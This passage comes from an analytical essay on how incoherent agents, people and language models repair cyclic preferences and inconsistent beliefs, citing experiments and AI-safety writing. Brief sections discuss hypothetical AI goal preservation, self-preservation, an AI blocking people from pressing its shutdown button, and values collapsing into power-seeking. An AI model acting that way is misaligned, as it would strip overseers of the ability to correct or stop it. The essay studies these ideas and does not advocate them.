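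Both results depend on treating everything an agent's beliefs imply as a further belief. Harman's version of conservatism counts only explicit beliefs, and a count of flips covers a fixed list of pairwise preferences, so Rott's argument does not directly refute either. But which repair is closest then depends on which preferences are on the list. Suppose the coffee drinker's one-lump coffee comes in either a white cup or a blue one, with a slight preference for white. The drinker prefers both to two lumps and prefers three lumps to both. Two of the old minimal repairs now take two flips each, because they have to reverse the same preference for each cup. The ranking with three lumps at the top still takes one flip, so it is now the only minimal repair.

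A defender of minimal change can accept much of this. In a standard model of AGM, the agent moves to the possibilities it finds most plausible given what it has learned. These count as the closest because the agent ranks them highest, and the ranking doesn't depend on counting sentences. The repair is then faithful because it follows the agent's judgments of plausibility, or of importance in the case of preferences, and calling it "closest" adds little.

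### One agent, several orderings

The statistical argument also assumes that there is one true ranking that errors distort. But a cycle can arise without errors, as it did for the person who ranked three flats by rent, by size and by commute, and then followed the majority of those rankings for each pair. The three minimal repairs of that cycle are exactly the three original rankings. Each repair therefore keeps one criterion and ignores the other two, which a person who cares about all three would be unlikely to want.

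Language models may be in a similar position. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven openly available models on four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the more populous of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They also chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the online Moral Machine study. For each task, each model was given all 1,225 pairs of items in both orders and four wordings, with random labels.

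If the answers came from a single ranking with independent noise, they would obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. When a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, its rate of picking A over C should be at least as high as the larger of those two rates. The models broke this rule by more than noise could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. When Chawla and colleagues held the wording and the order of the options fixed, the excess violations remained in every model and task, though they were tiny in one case (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations).

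They then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five orderings, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for every answer and 2 if two share them equally. Asterisks mark estimates that the fitting procedure did not settle on reliably.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
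|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In 19 of the 28 cases there was clearly more than one ordering. In most cases, the mixture also predicted answers about pairs it had not been fitted to at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

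The exact numbers are uncertain because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and several of the estimates are close to five. Mixing also can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 31B's moral choices fit one ordering but still broke the transitivity rule by more than independent noise would. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several orderings. The models are also fairly small, and larger ones may behave differently.

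If an agent really does mix several rankings, the single closest ranking can misdescribe it even when there is no cycle to repair. The same analysis of human answers to the moral dilemmas found one ordering behind 59% of them, which protects children and pregnant women. Another, behind 26%, protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal, at the expense of children and pregnant women. These answers came from many people, but suppose one agent drew on the orderings in the same proportions and followed each without error. Its most common answer on every pair would match the 59% ordering. Those majority answers would contain no cycle, and a repair based on them would discard the agent's other orderings.

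Sometimes an agent's conflicting orderings should be replaced with a single one. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, while Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the country. There is no reason to preserve these orderings as rival points of view. Questions of value can't be settled by a census, and an agent that still has to act must either weigh its orderings against one another or decide when each one applies. A list of majority preferences doesn't contain the information needed to do either.

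### What people do with their own inconsistencies

If faithfulness depends on the agent's own judgment, it makes sense to ask agents. Many people would take a guaranteed million dollars over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them would also take a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Together these choices violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, that a choice should not depend on outcomes the options share. The shared outcome here is an 89% chance of a million in the first pair and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Savage, an early subject, had made both choices himself. On reflection he reversed the second and called it correcting an error, though reversing the first would have been just as small a change.

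In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would follow. In their first experiment, students made their choices, read an argument for the opposite view, and chose again. Most kept their original choices. In the second, students read arguments on both sides before choosing. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball call it puzzling that these students found the argument against the principle more compelling, yet most of them chose in line with the principle on the problem above.

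Later experiments found much more revision. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted rules to make choices for them. One was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you get A over C. About 85% accepted each of six standard rules. Participants then chose between lotteries for real money and were shown any conflicts between their choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing.

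| Response to a conflict | All six rules (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 17% |
| Did both, or made changes that did not fit | 3% | 12% |

People were not simply obeying instructions. Only 11% accepted a reversed version of transitivity, on which preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring C to A. When their lottery choices conflicted with this rule, they dropped the rule half the time and never changed their choices to fit it.

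We can't tell from the percentages whether people changed as few choices as possible, because someone who reversed one lottery choice and someone who reversed two would both count as fitting the rule. Still, people who wanted to protect their lottery choices could have kept them all by dropping the rule, and few people dropped it.

Benjamin and colleagues gave students hypothetical choices about retirement investments. They recruited 596 students, and the results here are for the 237 who came back for a second session a few weeks later. When the students had chosen differently in two versions of the same problem, they revised towards consistency 46% of the time. When they had chosen consistently and the researchers asked them to reconsider anyway, they changed their choices only 2% of the time. They revised cycles 73% of the time. By the end of the second session, the share of possible cycles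 that occurred had fallen from 38% to 5%.

When someone gives two conflicting answers to one problem, changing either is a smallest repair, so minimality doesn't determine which to change. The students' revisions leaned somewhat towards the riskier investment. Using a statistical model, the researchers attribute this to students who had favoured risk all along making fewer random errors, though they warn that this depends on the model being right. They also expected people to revise towards whatever they had chosen in the simpler version, but found no support for that.

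For cycles, the researchers asked the student to rank all the options in the cycle afresh or decline, rather than asking which choice to reverse. A new ranking could reverse more choices than necessary, and the 73% includes any that did. So the result supports the claim that people want to remove cycles, but not the claim that they prefer the closest repair. Of the refusals, 46% came from students who said they didn't know which option they preferred, and only 15% from students who found the options equally good.

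Some inconsistencies persisted after reflection. Students sometimes chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe one. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. A repair that removed this pattern would go against what these students apparently still wanted.

In all such experiments, people may revise because they sense that the experimenter wants them to. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the main approaches as involving some form of "education" or "preaching". The reversed rules and the 2% rate for consistent answers suggest that pressure to agree is not the main cause of the revisions. But Benjamin and colleagues concede that their wording ("in one question you chose" this, "but in another" that) hinted at a mistake.

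### Is there a coherent agent underneath?

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to any attempt to recover a person's true preferences by removing errors. They argue that economists who do this picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent. For example, a cafeteria customer might choose cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. The customer may have all the facts and reason flawlessly, but find cake more tempting when it is close by. In that case neither choice is a mistake, and removing errors would leave a preference that still depends on how the food is arranged.

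The objection applies to both the statistical argument for the fewest flips and the theorem about the swaps index, since each assumes that a true ranking exists. It also affects how to interpret the experiments. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students why they had revised inconsistent choices, 46% of the answers were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers take the second answer to mean that the students had come to understand their preferences better. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden could instead take it literally and conclude that the experiment had produced new preferences.

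If reconsideration uncovers preferences that were already there, a student's revised choices should match across the two sessions more often than the original ones. The match rate rose, but only from 68% to 72%. This is some evidence of a stable core of preferences, but weak evidence that the core is a complete ranking. A student who had picked up the same new habit in both sessions would also show this rise.

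Daniel Hausman defends a more modest version of purification, which Benjamin and colleagues adopt. On this view, a purified preference is an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can affirm or dispute. It need not already exist in the person's mind. Minimal repair then has a limited use, which is to propose accounts close to what the person has already said. The coffee drinker may consider all three closest rankings and reject them because the cups with one and two lumps taste the same.

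## Does an agent that becomes coherent have a reason to stay close to what it valued?

A coffee drinker with cyclic preferences has to decide whether to become coherent and, if so, which coherent preferences to adopt. Money-pump arguments bear only on the first decision, because any ranking of the cups, even one chosen at random, would stop the losses. Any reason to stay close to the old preferences must therefore come from a different argument.

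The arguments don't fully settle the first question either, because an agent can sometimes stop the losses and keep its cyclic preferences. In the version of the pump that works on people who look ahead, the drinker pays a penny at the start because they expect to accept a later offer. They could instead plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan, even though they will prefer three lumps to their one when the last offer comes. Philosophers call this resolute choice. The drinker keeps the original cup and the penny, and their preferences remain cyclic. *On money pumps* shows more generally that behaviour can meet none of the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps and take full advantage of its opportunities.

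### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to reform?

Grace assumes that incoherent agents want to reform, but adds that it isn't clear they should by their own standards. The drinker lost the penny through three trades and considered each one an improvement. It is hard to see why the single preference for keeping the penny should outweigh the three that led to its loss.

Suppose an agent considers an apple worth both exactly $1 and exactly $2. It will pay $2 for an apple and then sell it for $1. It ends up with a dollar less, but by its own valuations it has lost nothing, because both trades were fair and $1 is therefore worth as much as $2. It would gain nothing by settling on one price, and it would object no more to adding a third, which would make it less coherent.

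One solution is to distinguish the agent's direct preferences from those that follow only by combining others. The agent prefers $2 to $1 when it compares them directly, and counts them as equal only because it counts each as equal to the apple. If it gives priority to direct comparisons and looks at the overall result of its trades, it has a reason to settle on one price but no similar reason to add a third. Grace's software assistant, which wastes money on gym memberships, is in this position because it prefers having money to not having it. An agent that gave indirect comparisons as much weight as direct ones would not have this reason to settle on one price.

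The inconsistency between the agent's two apple prices affects only what it would trade, directly or indirectly, for apples or dollars. If the agent also values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one price and two at the other, so the inconsistency extends to bread. It doesn't extend to a promise the agent wouldn't break at any price. One inconsistent valuation therefore doesn't make an agent indifferent between everything, whereas a contradiction in classical logic implies every other claim.

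With pairwise preferences, the problem is confined to a single tangle. That tangle contains only three options in the six-option example, but all of them in the five-option example. Even within a tangle, the agent has to treat the options as equal only if it accepts every chain, and people whose preferences contain a cycle rarely do.

### The argument from protecting goals

The best-known reason to expect an agent to stay close to what it valued comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, explains why they would then protect those goals. An agent considering a change to itself predicts what the changed version would do and judges the result by its present goals. An agent that loves books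 would refuse to be given a taste for burning them, because it would see that the changed version would destroy what it now cares about.

Omohundro allows three exceptions to the claim that agents will try to preserve their utility functions. A utility function might refer to its own stored contents, so that the agent gets the most utility by altering them. Storing the function might take a lot of resources, and the agent might delete parts it never expects to use. And an agent might gain by visibly changing its utility function to value revenge, because that would deter others from harming it.

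Existing systems show some evidence of stable goals. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) compares the first and last prompts from 54 runs in which language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and reports that certain values were remarkably stable. But these are only stated values. One model kept the same vocabulary of values through more than 100 rounds of changes that a blind judge couldn't tell apart, so the stability may partly reflect how little was changing.

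Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent has a utility function to protect, and an agent with a cycle in its preferences doesn't have one. This limits what seems to be a strong argument against arbitrary repair, that an agent judging every candidate ranking by its current goals would not choose one at random. Omohundro recognises that realistic agents have conflicting goals, such as playing chess and playing checkers, and must decide how to weigh them, but the incoherent agent has not made that decision.

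*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds a similar gap in the argument that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. Staying in operation may help an agent achieve one of its goals but hinder another, such as respecting what people want. So we can't conclude that self-preservation serves the agent's goals as a whole without knowing what they are and how the agent balances them. The same is true of keeping a particular preference. Keeping "one lump over two" serves that preference, but if it is part of a cycle, the agent has to give up another preference to become coherent.

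### What conflicting preferences can still rule out

*One path to coherence* takes the pessimistic view that if an agent's preferences supplied a correct way to resolve a cycle, there would be no cycle to resolve. This is right about which cup the drinker should rank first. If all three cups are available, the drinker would rather have a repair that leads to one lump than a repair that leads to two, two rather than three, and three rather than one, so the drinker's preferences among the repairs are cyclic too.

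But the drinker's preferences do rule out half of the six rankings. Two rankings with the same cup at the top differ only when that cup is unavailable, and the drinker has a preference about that case:

| Ranking the drinker can reject | Better ranking with the same first choice | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| One, three, two | One, two, three | Two or three lumps |
| Two, one, three | Two, three, one | One or three lumps |
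| Three, two, one | Three, one, two | One or two lumps |

The rankings in the middle column are the three minimal repairs. The drinker can reject the arbitrary repairs by consulting the same preferences that conflict.

The same reasoning works with more options. If a ranking puts two neighbouring options in the opposite order to the agent's preference, swapping them changes the agent's choice only when it would otherwise have taken the one it likes less. An agent that compares every pair can therefore reject every ranking except those in which it prefers each option to the next one down. In these rankings every flip is necessary, because undoing any one alone would create a cycle.

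For the five-option agent, nine of the 120 rankings survive. One is the minimal repair, A, B, C, D, E, and the other eight flip between three and five preferences. The agent can't reject any of the nine by this method, because each keeps some preference that another reverses. For example, E, A, B, C, D flips three preferences but keeps "E over A", which the minimal repair reverses. So an agent that judges repairs by its current preferences, one choice at a time, has a reason to avoid needless flips, but no reason yet to make as few as possible. Choosing a repair by its number of flips requires the further judgment that all flips matter equally.

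This limited kind of fidelity also takes little computation. The agent can start with any ranking and keep swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Each swap removes one flip, so with thirty options it needs at most 435 swaps. An agent that ends up with a purely arbitrary ranking has skipped a step it could easily have taken.

Preferences outside a cycle give more guidance. In the six-option example, they settle the order of the two groups. An agent may also have concerns that bear on the cycle itself, and *One path to coherence* recommends that people check for these first. For instance, a drinker who worries about their teeth has a reason to choose the repair that starts with one lump.

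### Replacing many values with a simpler one

Grace guesses that agents will usually end up much as they started, only less conflicted. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something else, such as red squares. This is plausible for exchange rates, where the agent can compromise on a number in between, but there is no such midpoint when an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Grace also thinks the right way to correct incoherent preferences may not be well defined, in which case what an agent does will depend on its design.

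AI researcher Richard Ngo (2023), in *Value systematization*, describes a process that could take an agent much further from its original values. He defines systematization as learning to represent old values as examples or special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may conclude that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that seems useful.

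An agent becoming coherent has to balance simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of its existing values and goals. An AI system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiles of resources might come to see all of these as ways of gaining power over the world. If one principle covers almost all of an agent's values, a value that doesn't fit adds disproportionate complexity, and the agent may drop it. How close the agent stays to its earlier values therefore depends on how much weight it gives to simplicity. Ngo doubts that agents would end up wanting only to fill the universe with some trivial object, because their earlier selves would find that goal alien and resist it.

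A commenter on the post asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value a simpler W. If W merely generates the other three, the commenter argued, the agent can use it as a shortcut and check the results against the originals. Ngo replied that the originals are often too poorly defined for this. Someone may think it right to divert a runaway trolley with a lever and wrong to push a person in front of it, and also think that using a lever or one's hands makes no moral difference. That person has no settled answer to check against. Keeping the old values means keeping inconsistencies like this, and Ngo expects a capable mind to notice and correct them.

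This reply is strongest where values conflict, which is where an incoherent agent needs help. But the agent can often resolve a conflict without replacing either value, by weighting them or adding an exception that gives one priority in a given kind of case. Another commenter compared this to chess experts, whose rules gain detail and exceptions as they improve. Ngo accepts that the theory is speculative and that people rarely feel an urge to systematise their tastes in food.

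### How many endpoints, and which ones survive?

According to *One path to coherence*, an agent that starts with one or two minor oddities should have few possible endpoints, and one that starts with thoroughly scrambled preferences should have many, provided that the process favours simple changes. The number of surviving rankings roughly illustrates this. An agent with five options and coherent preferences has one. The running example has nine, and an agent whose options each win two comparisons and lose two has fifteen.

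The running example is only one flip away from coherence, but it has nine surviving rankings, more than half as many as the most tangled case. The proviso about simple changes matters because an agent that looks for the smallest change will flip "E over A", while one that merely avoids needless flips could end up at any of the nine. According to the post, training on text prediction should leave less room for a model to drift than reinforcement learning with rare rewards, because text prediction constrains the model closely.

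Competition could narrow the range of repairs further, though not necessarily towards the agent's old values. If many agents repair the same cycle in different ways, those whose repairs preserve resources will tend to survive better or control more of their environment, even if none had a reason to choose one repair over another. Agents that only redescribe their options will keep paying the trader and lose resources. *Agency and Coherence* adds that the pressure grows once some agents are coherent, because they can seek out and exploit incoherent ones. A model that trains alone faces less of this pressure.

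All three of the coffee drinker's minimal repairs stop the money pump equally well, so competition favors none of them unless their other effects differ. If sugar is expensive, the drinker who ends up preferring one lump saves the most. In general, competition favors repairs that protect the agent's resources, whether or not they resemble what the agent used to want.

The strength of these pressures is uncertain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* says that they may often be too weak to matter and that they apply only to entities with preferences that their own choices might thwart. Grace notes that the pressures haven't made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. Omohundro expects a stronger effect in self-improving machines, because markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting, whereas a machine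 that can inspect itself has an incentive to remove every possible weakness, if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

### Bargaining between parts of an agent

An agent may also contain several subagents, each with a coherent ranking. In a model from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, the agent gives up what it has only if every subagent agrees. The person choosing between three flats by rent, size and commute would then stay in whichever flat they already had, because every move makes at least one criterion worse. Nobody could lead them through a cycle of moves, but they would also have no preference between the flats.

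However, vetoes can waste opportunities. Suppose a couple has an even chance of winning a mountain holiday or a seaside one. Whichever they win, the organiser will offer to swap it for the other plus a dollar. One partner prefers the mountains, the other prefers the sea, and both care about this more than about the dollar. If each vetoes any swap that would take away their favourite, they have an even chance of each holiday. If both give up their vetoes, they have the same chances and are sure to get the dollar too.

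Both partners therefore gain from the deal, but each does better by keeping their own veto, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which subagents can escape if they trust one another or can make binding commitments. They would then act more like a single agent with a complete ranking.

A sensible bargain keeps every preference that all the subagents share, so the resulting agent should stay close to the original on those points. On other preferences, the result depends on the subagents' bargaining power. Ngo warns that coalitions could leave some parts of an agent with almost no influence. A value can then disappear even though the subagent that held it took part in the negotiation.

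Some gains aren't worth changing what one values to get them. Before having children, a person may be equally happy with any child they might have. Once they have a child, they would refuse money to have had a different one. They could make sure they would accept the money by arranging in advance never to become attached to a particular child, but few parents would consider that an improvement.

### Do preferences have to be complete?

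An agent like the person with three flats violates completeness, the rule that for any two options an agent must prefer one or be indifferent between them. A gap in preferences is different from indifference: someone who is indifferent between two jobs will choose either one if its salary goes up by a dollar, while someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music may still be unable to rank them after such a raise.

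John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, objects that this theorem doesn't mention losses, and argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or choose options that are worse by its own standards. Money-pump arguments are meant to show this, but they rest on further assumptions. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends each of the axioms with such arguments. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that Gustafsson argues for completeness first and then relies on it to defend the others.

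The money pump for completeness works on someone who has the medical job and can't rank it against the musical one. They might switch to music, then switch back to the same medical job at a slightly lower salary. Each step is permissible, but they end up worse off than they started. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Following this policy never requires acting against a preference, because the person didn't prefer the lower-paid medical job to music.

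Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent following a rule of this kind never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The agent looks ahead at the plans its preferences allow and avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. Its preferences may have gaps, but they must not contain a cycle in which it strictly prefers even one option to the next.

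This lets an agent with a cycle repair it more gently, by withdrawing a preference instead of reversing it. The coffee drinker could give up "three over one" and leave that pair unranked, without forming a new preference for one lump over three. This still doesn't determine which of the three preferences to withdraw.

Wentworth and David Lorell object to Thornley's position because, they argue, incomplete preferences lead agents to choose strictly worse options. Petersen denies this. Another worry is that an agent's past choices would gradually fill the gaps in its preferences, until it behaved as if they were complete. Petersen proves that this can't happen if the set of available options stays fixed. If new options keep appearing, some of the gaps can close in practice, but never all of them.

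A mule that can't rank hay against water might pick one at random. Once it sets off towards the hay, it acts just as it would if it had preferred hay all along. Petersen considers this harmless because the mule could equally have picked water. A commenter on Petersen's proof found this unconvincing, with AI systems in mind that are supposed to have no preference about whether anyone presses their shutdown button. If such a system arbitrarily picks a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then prevents people from pressing it, it is not very reassuring that it might have picked another plan.

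Gaps in an agent's preferences have drawbacks even when nobody can exploit them. Suppose an agent can't rank apples against oranges at any rate of exchange, but always prefers more of each. It can have one apple and one orange for certain, or toss a coin for either three apples or three oranges. The toss gives an average of one and a half of each, so an agent that goes by averages prefers it, even though it prefers neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, for agents with a sufficiently rich set of incomplete preferences, any theory that forbids this pattern conflicts with independence, another of the four axioms.

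### Is coherence natural for a trained mind?

An agent's reason to protect its goals can also be a reason not to become fully coherent. On one view, training gives an agent many values that influence it in different situations, rather than a single fixed goal. Such an agent would refuse a pill that would turn it into an expected utility maximiser, because the pill would destroy most of what it cares about. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly describes having many values as part of what keeps intelligence balanced and adaptable in an unpredictable world, rather than as a flaw that a superintelligence would remove.

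*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options* suggests that expected utility maximisers (von Neumann–Morgenstern, or VNM, agents) may be only one of several stable forms that a mind can grow into. A possible alternative is an economy, which has no fixed utility function. People who fear a flood spend money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence if it never comes, so the economy's goals in dry years depend on how likely floods seemed beforehand. Economies still become more powerful over time. The post acknowledges that it lacks a mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from invaders and thieves, but says it also lacks one of how a utility maximiser keeps control of its own parts.

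Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found significant incoherence in even the most capable language models they tested. But *contra strong coherence* predicts that the AI system that decides humanity's future, for better or worse, will be a strongly coherent maximiser of expected utility. One reason to expect this is that parts of a mind that work together get more done than parts that obstruct one another, so a small coherent group might come to dominate the rest. The agent's values would then be close to that group's and possibly far from those of the other parts.

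Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version of this idea in a comment on the post about alternative forms of mind. The hypothesis is that even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually override a strong concern for acting virtuously, once the agent became smart and reflective enough. Byrnes has not seen a good argument for it, and thinks that most wants survive reflection because the agent would use its current wants to judge any plan to remove one, and would rate the plan badly. But Byrnes accepts that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will affect it more than agents that also care about other things.

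## What happens when language models are made more consistent?

Researchers can measure a language model's preferences or beliefs, make the model more consistent by prompting or training, and then measure them again. So far, the models have passed more consistency checks but have not reliably forecast better, and training has reduced some kinds of misbehaviour but strengthened others.

Most of these experiments change consistency rather than coherence. In machine learning, a "consistent" model gives the same answer when someone rewords, reformats or repeats a question. A model could be perfectly consistent and still have cyclic preferences if, in every wording, it preferred one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. Another model could rank the options from most sugar to least in one wording and from least to most in another, so that each ranking is coherent but the model is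 inconsistent. None of the experiments compares a minimal repair with an arbitrary one, so they provide only indirect evidence about that comparison.

### How coherent are current models?

More capable models tend to have fewer cycles in their preferences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, chose one and then had to answer it. The 200 questions, mostly from Quora, fell into ten categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The researchers arranged them in 20 sets of ten, one from each category, and each model compared every pair within a set. They estimated how likely three randomly chosen questions were to form a cycle. This probability fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67.

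Part of the trend comes from position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first (or second). With the order of options randomised, a model that always picked the first option would form cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Leaving out the six most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. In a second experiment, where models chose between work tasks from the GDPval benchmark, leaving out the seven most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is not statistically significant.

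Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, since a model with cycles is incoherent whatever caused them. That is right if the worry is that a trader could exploit the model, but the right repair depends on the cause. If a cycle comes from position bias, asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers can remove it without dropping any of the model's preferences. Removing a cycle that survives this correction requires choosing which preference to drop. The evidence that capable models have fewer cycles of this second kind is weaker.

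Preferences can also be coherent without anyone having intended them. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. On average, such a question had about a 14% chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar one, compared with 50% if the models had no preference. If a preference like this is stable, there is no reason to expect that making the model more coherent would remove it.

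A model's choices can be transitive without being consistent across prompts. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models scored at or near the maximum for transitivity. But a model could value an option differently when the option was moved to another place in the menu or when a clearly worse third option was added. These shifts mostly changed the strength of a preference, so they affected the choice only when two options were nearly tied. Transitivity may be easier to achieve here than in the Quora experiment, because options that differ in only two numbers are easy to score on a single scale.

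Beliefs show a similar pattern of frequent but small violations. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate how strongly the model treats a claim as true, false or neither. "Neither" covers claims about invented things, such as a made-up city in a made-up country.

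For each pair of claims, x and P, they collected these three probabilities for x, for P and for "given x, P". They then checked whether a single probability measure could produce all nine numbers. In the three-valued logic they use, "given x, P" is true only if P is true and x isn't false, so it can't be more likely to be true than P. Estimates of 0.93 for "given x, P" and 0.90 for P would break this rule, but by only 0.03.

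At most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent for every combination of model and subject area, but the nearest coherent numbers were usually close. The root-mean-square adjustment per probability had a median of 1.5 percentage points for claims about city locations, 5.2 for medical claims and 6.2 for word definitions. By the same measure, the earlier example about rain and warmth needed 8.2 points.

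These distances probably understate the incoherence of each model's beliefs as a whole, because the test covered only two claims at a time. Credences can pass every such test and still conflict, as in the example of the three horses. The figures also depend on how accurately the probes measure the models' beliefs. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Dies and colleagues also measured how stable a model's beliefs are. They looked at the other claims the model doesn't reject, and defined a belief's stability as the share of those claims that the model can take as given without losing the belief. They matched beliefs that the model held about equally strongly, then had a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, though the uncertainty was large in most of them. Stability isn't always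 good, because a false belief that resisted all evidence would be very stable.

### Does repairing forecasts make them more accurate?

The clearest experiment on repairing beliefs is in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), where Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested models on ten rules of probability. For example, the forecasts for an event and its negation must add up to 1, and the forecast for "P and Q" must equal the forecast for P times the forecast for Q given P. The researchers measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

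Violations were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke the negation rule by more than a small tolerance in over half of cases. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and the Brier penalty ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure.

This suggested that making a forecaster more consistent might make it more accurate. The researchers built ArbitrageForecaster to test this. It asks a model the original question and some related ones, treats the answers as market prices, and finds the coherent forecasts that would guarantee the largest profit against them. If the model gives 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, these forecasts are about 0.45 and 0.55. They are also the closest coherent credences by the version of binary KL divergence whose average is weighted by the repaired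 credences. So in cases like this, ArbitrageForecaster minimally repairs a few answers at a time.

The repair didn't make the system fully consistent, even on the rule it used. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. Repairing each of the first two answers against the next one gives about 0.55 for the original question and 0.65 for its paraphrase, so the two forecasts still differ. Repeating the process narrows these gaps. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, up to four rounds of repair made forecasts steadily more consistent on negation and paraphrase. But Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement in accuracy, or in consistency on rules they hadn't used for the repair.

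This doesn't contradict the dominance theorem, which guarantees a lower total penalty across all the related questions but not a lower penalty on each one. ArbitrageForecaster reports only the repaired answer to the original question, and that answer can be worse than the one it replaced. In the example with 0.5 and 0.6, suppose the claim turns out to be true. The logarithmic penalty for the negation falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the penalty for the claim rises from 0.69 to 0.80. The total falls by only 0.01.

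Averaging two answers can still help over many questions if their errors are independent, as Lindley, Tversky and Brown pointed out for human judgments. But a model given the same question in two forms may well make much the same mistake both times, so averaging would cancel little of the error.

A forecaster can also pass many checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The expected evidence rule requires a forecast to equal the average of two conditional forecasts, one assuming that some event happens and one assuming that it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case. Answering 50% every time satisfies seven of their ten rules in total. It fails the multiplication rule, because 50% times 50% is 25%, and it also fails a longer version of that rule and a rule about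 "or".

When the researchers measured violations by the trader's profit, the two multiplication rules best predicted accuracy. Demanding rules are therefore more informative than easy ones. But passing the full set of rules would not guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster that picked one possible world and became certain of it would pass them all.

### Why can't consistency alone identify the truth?

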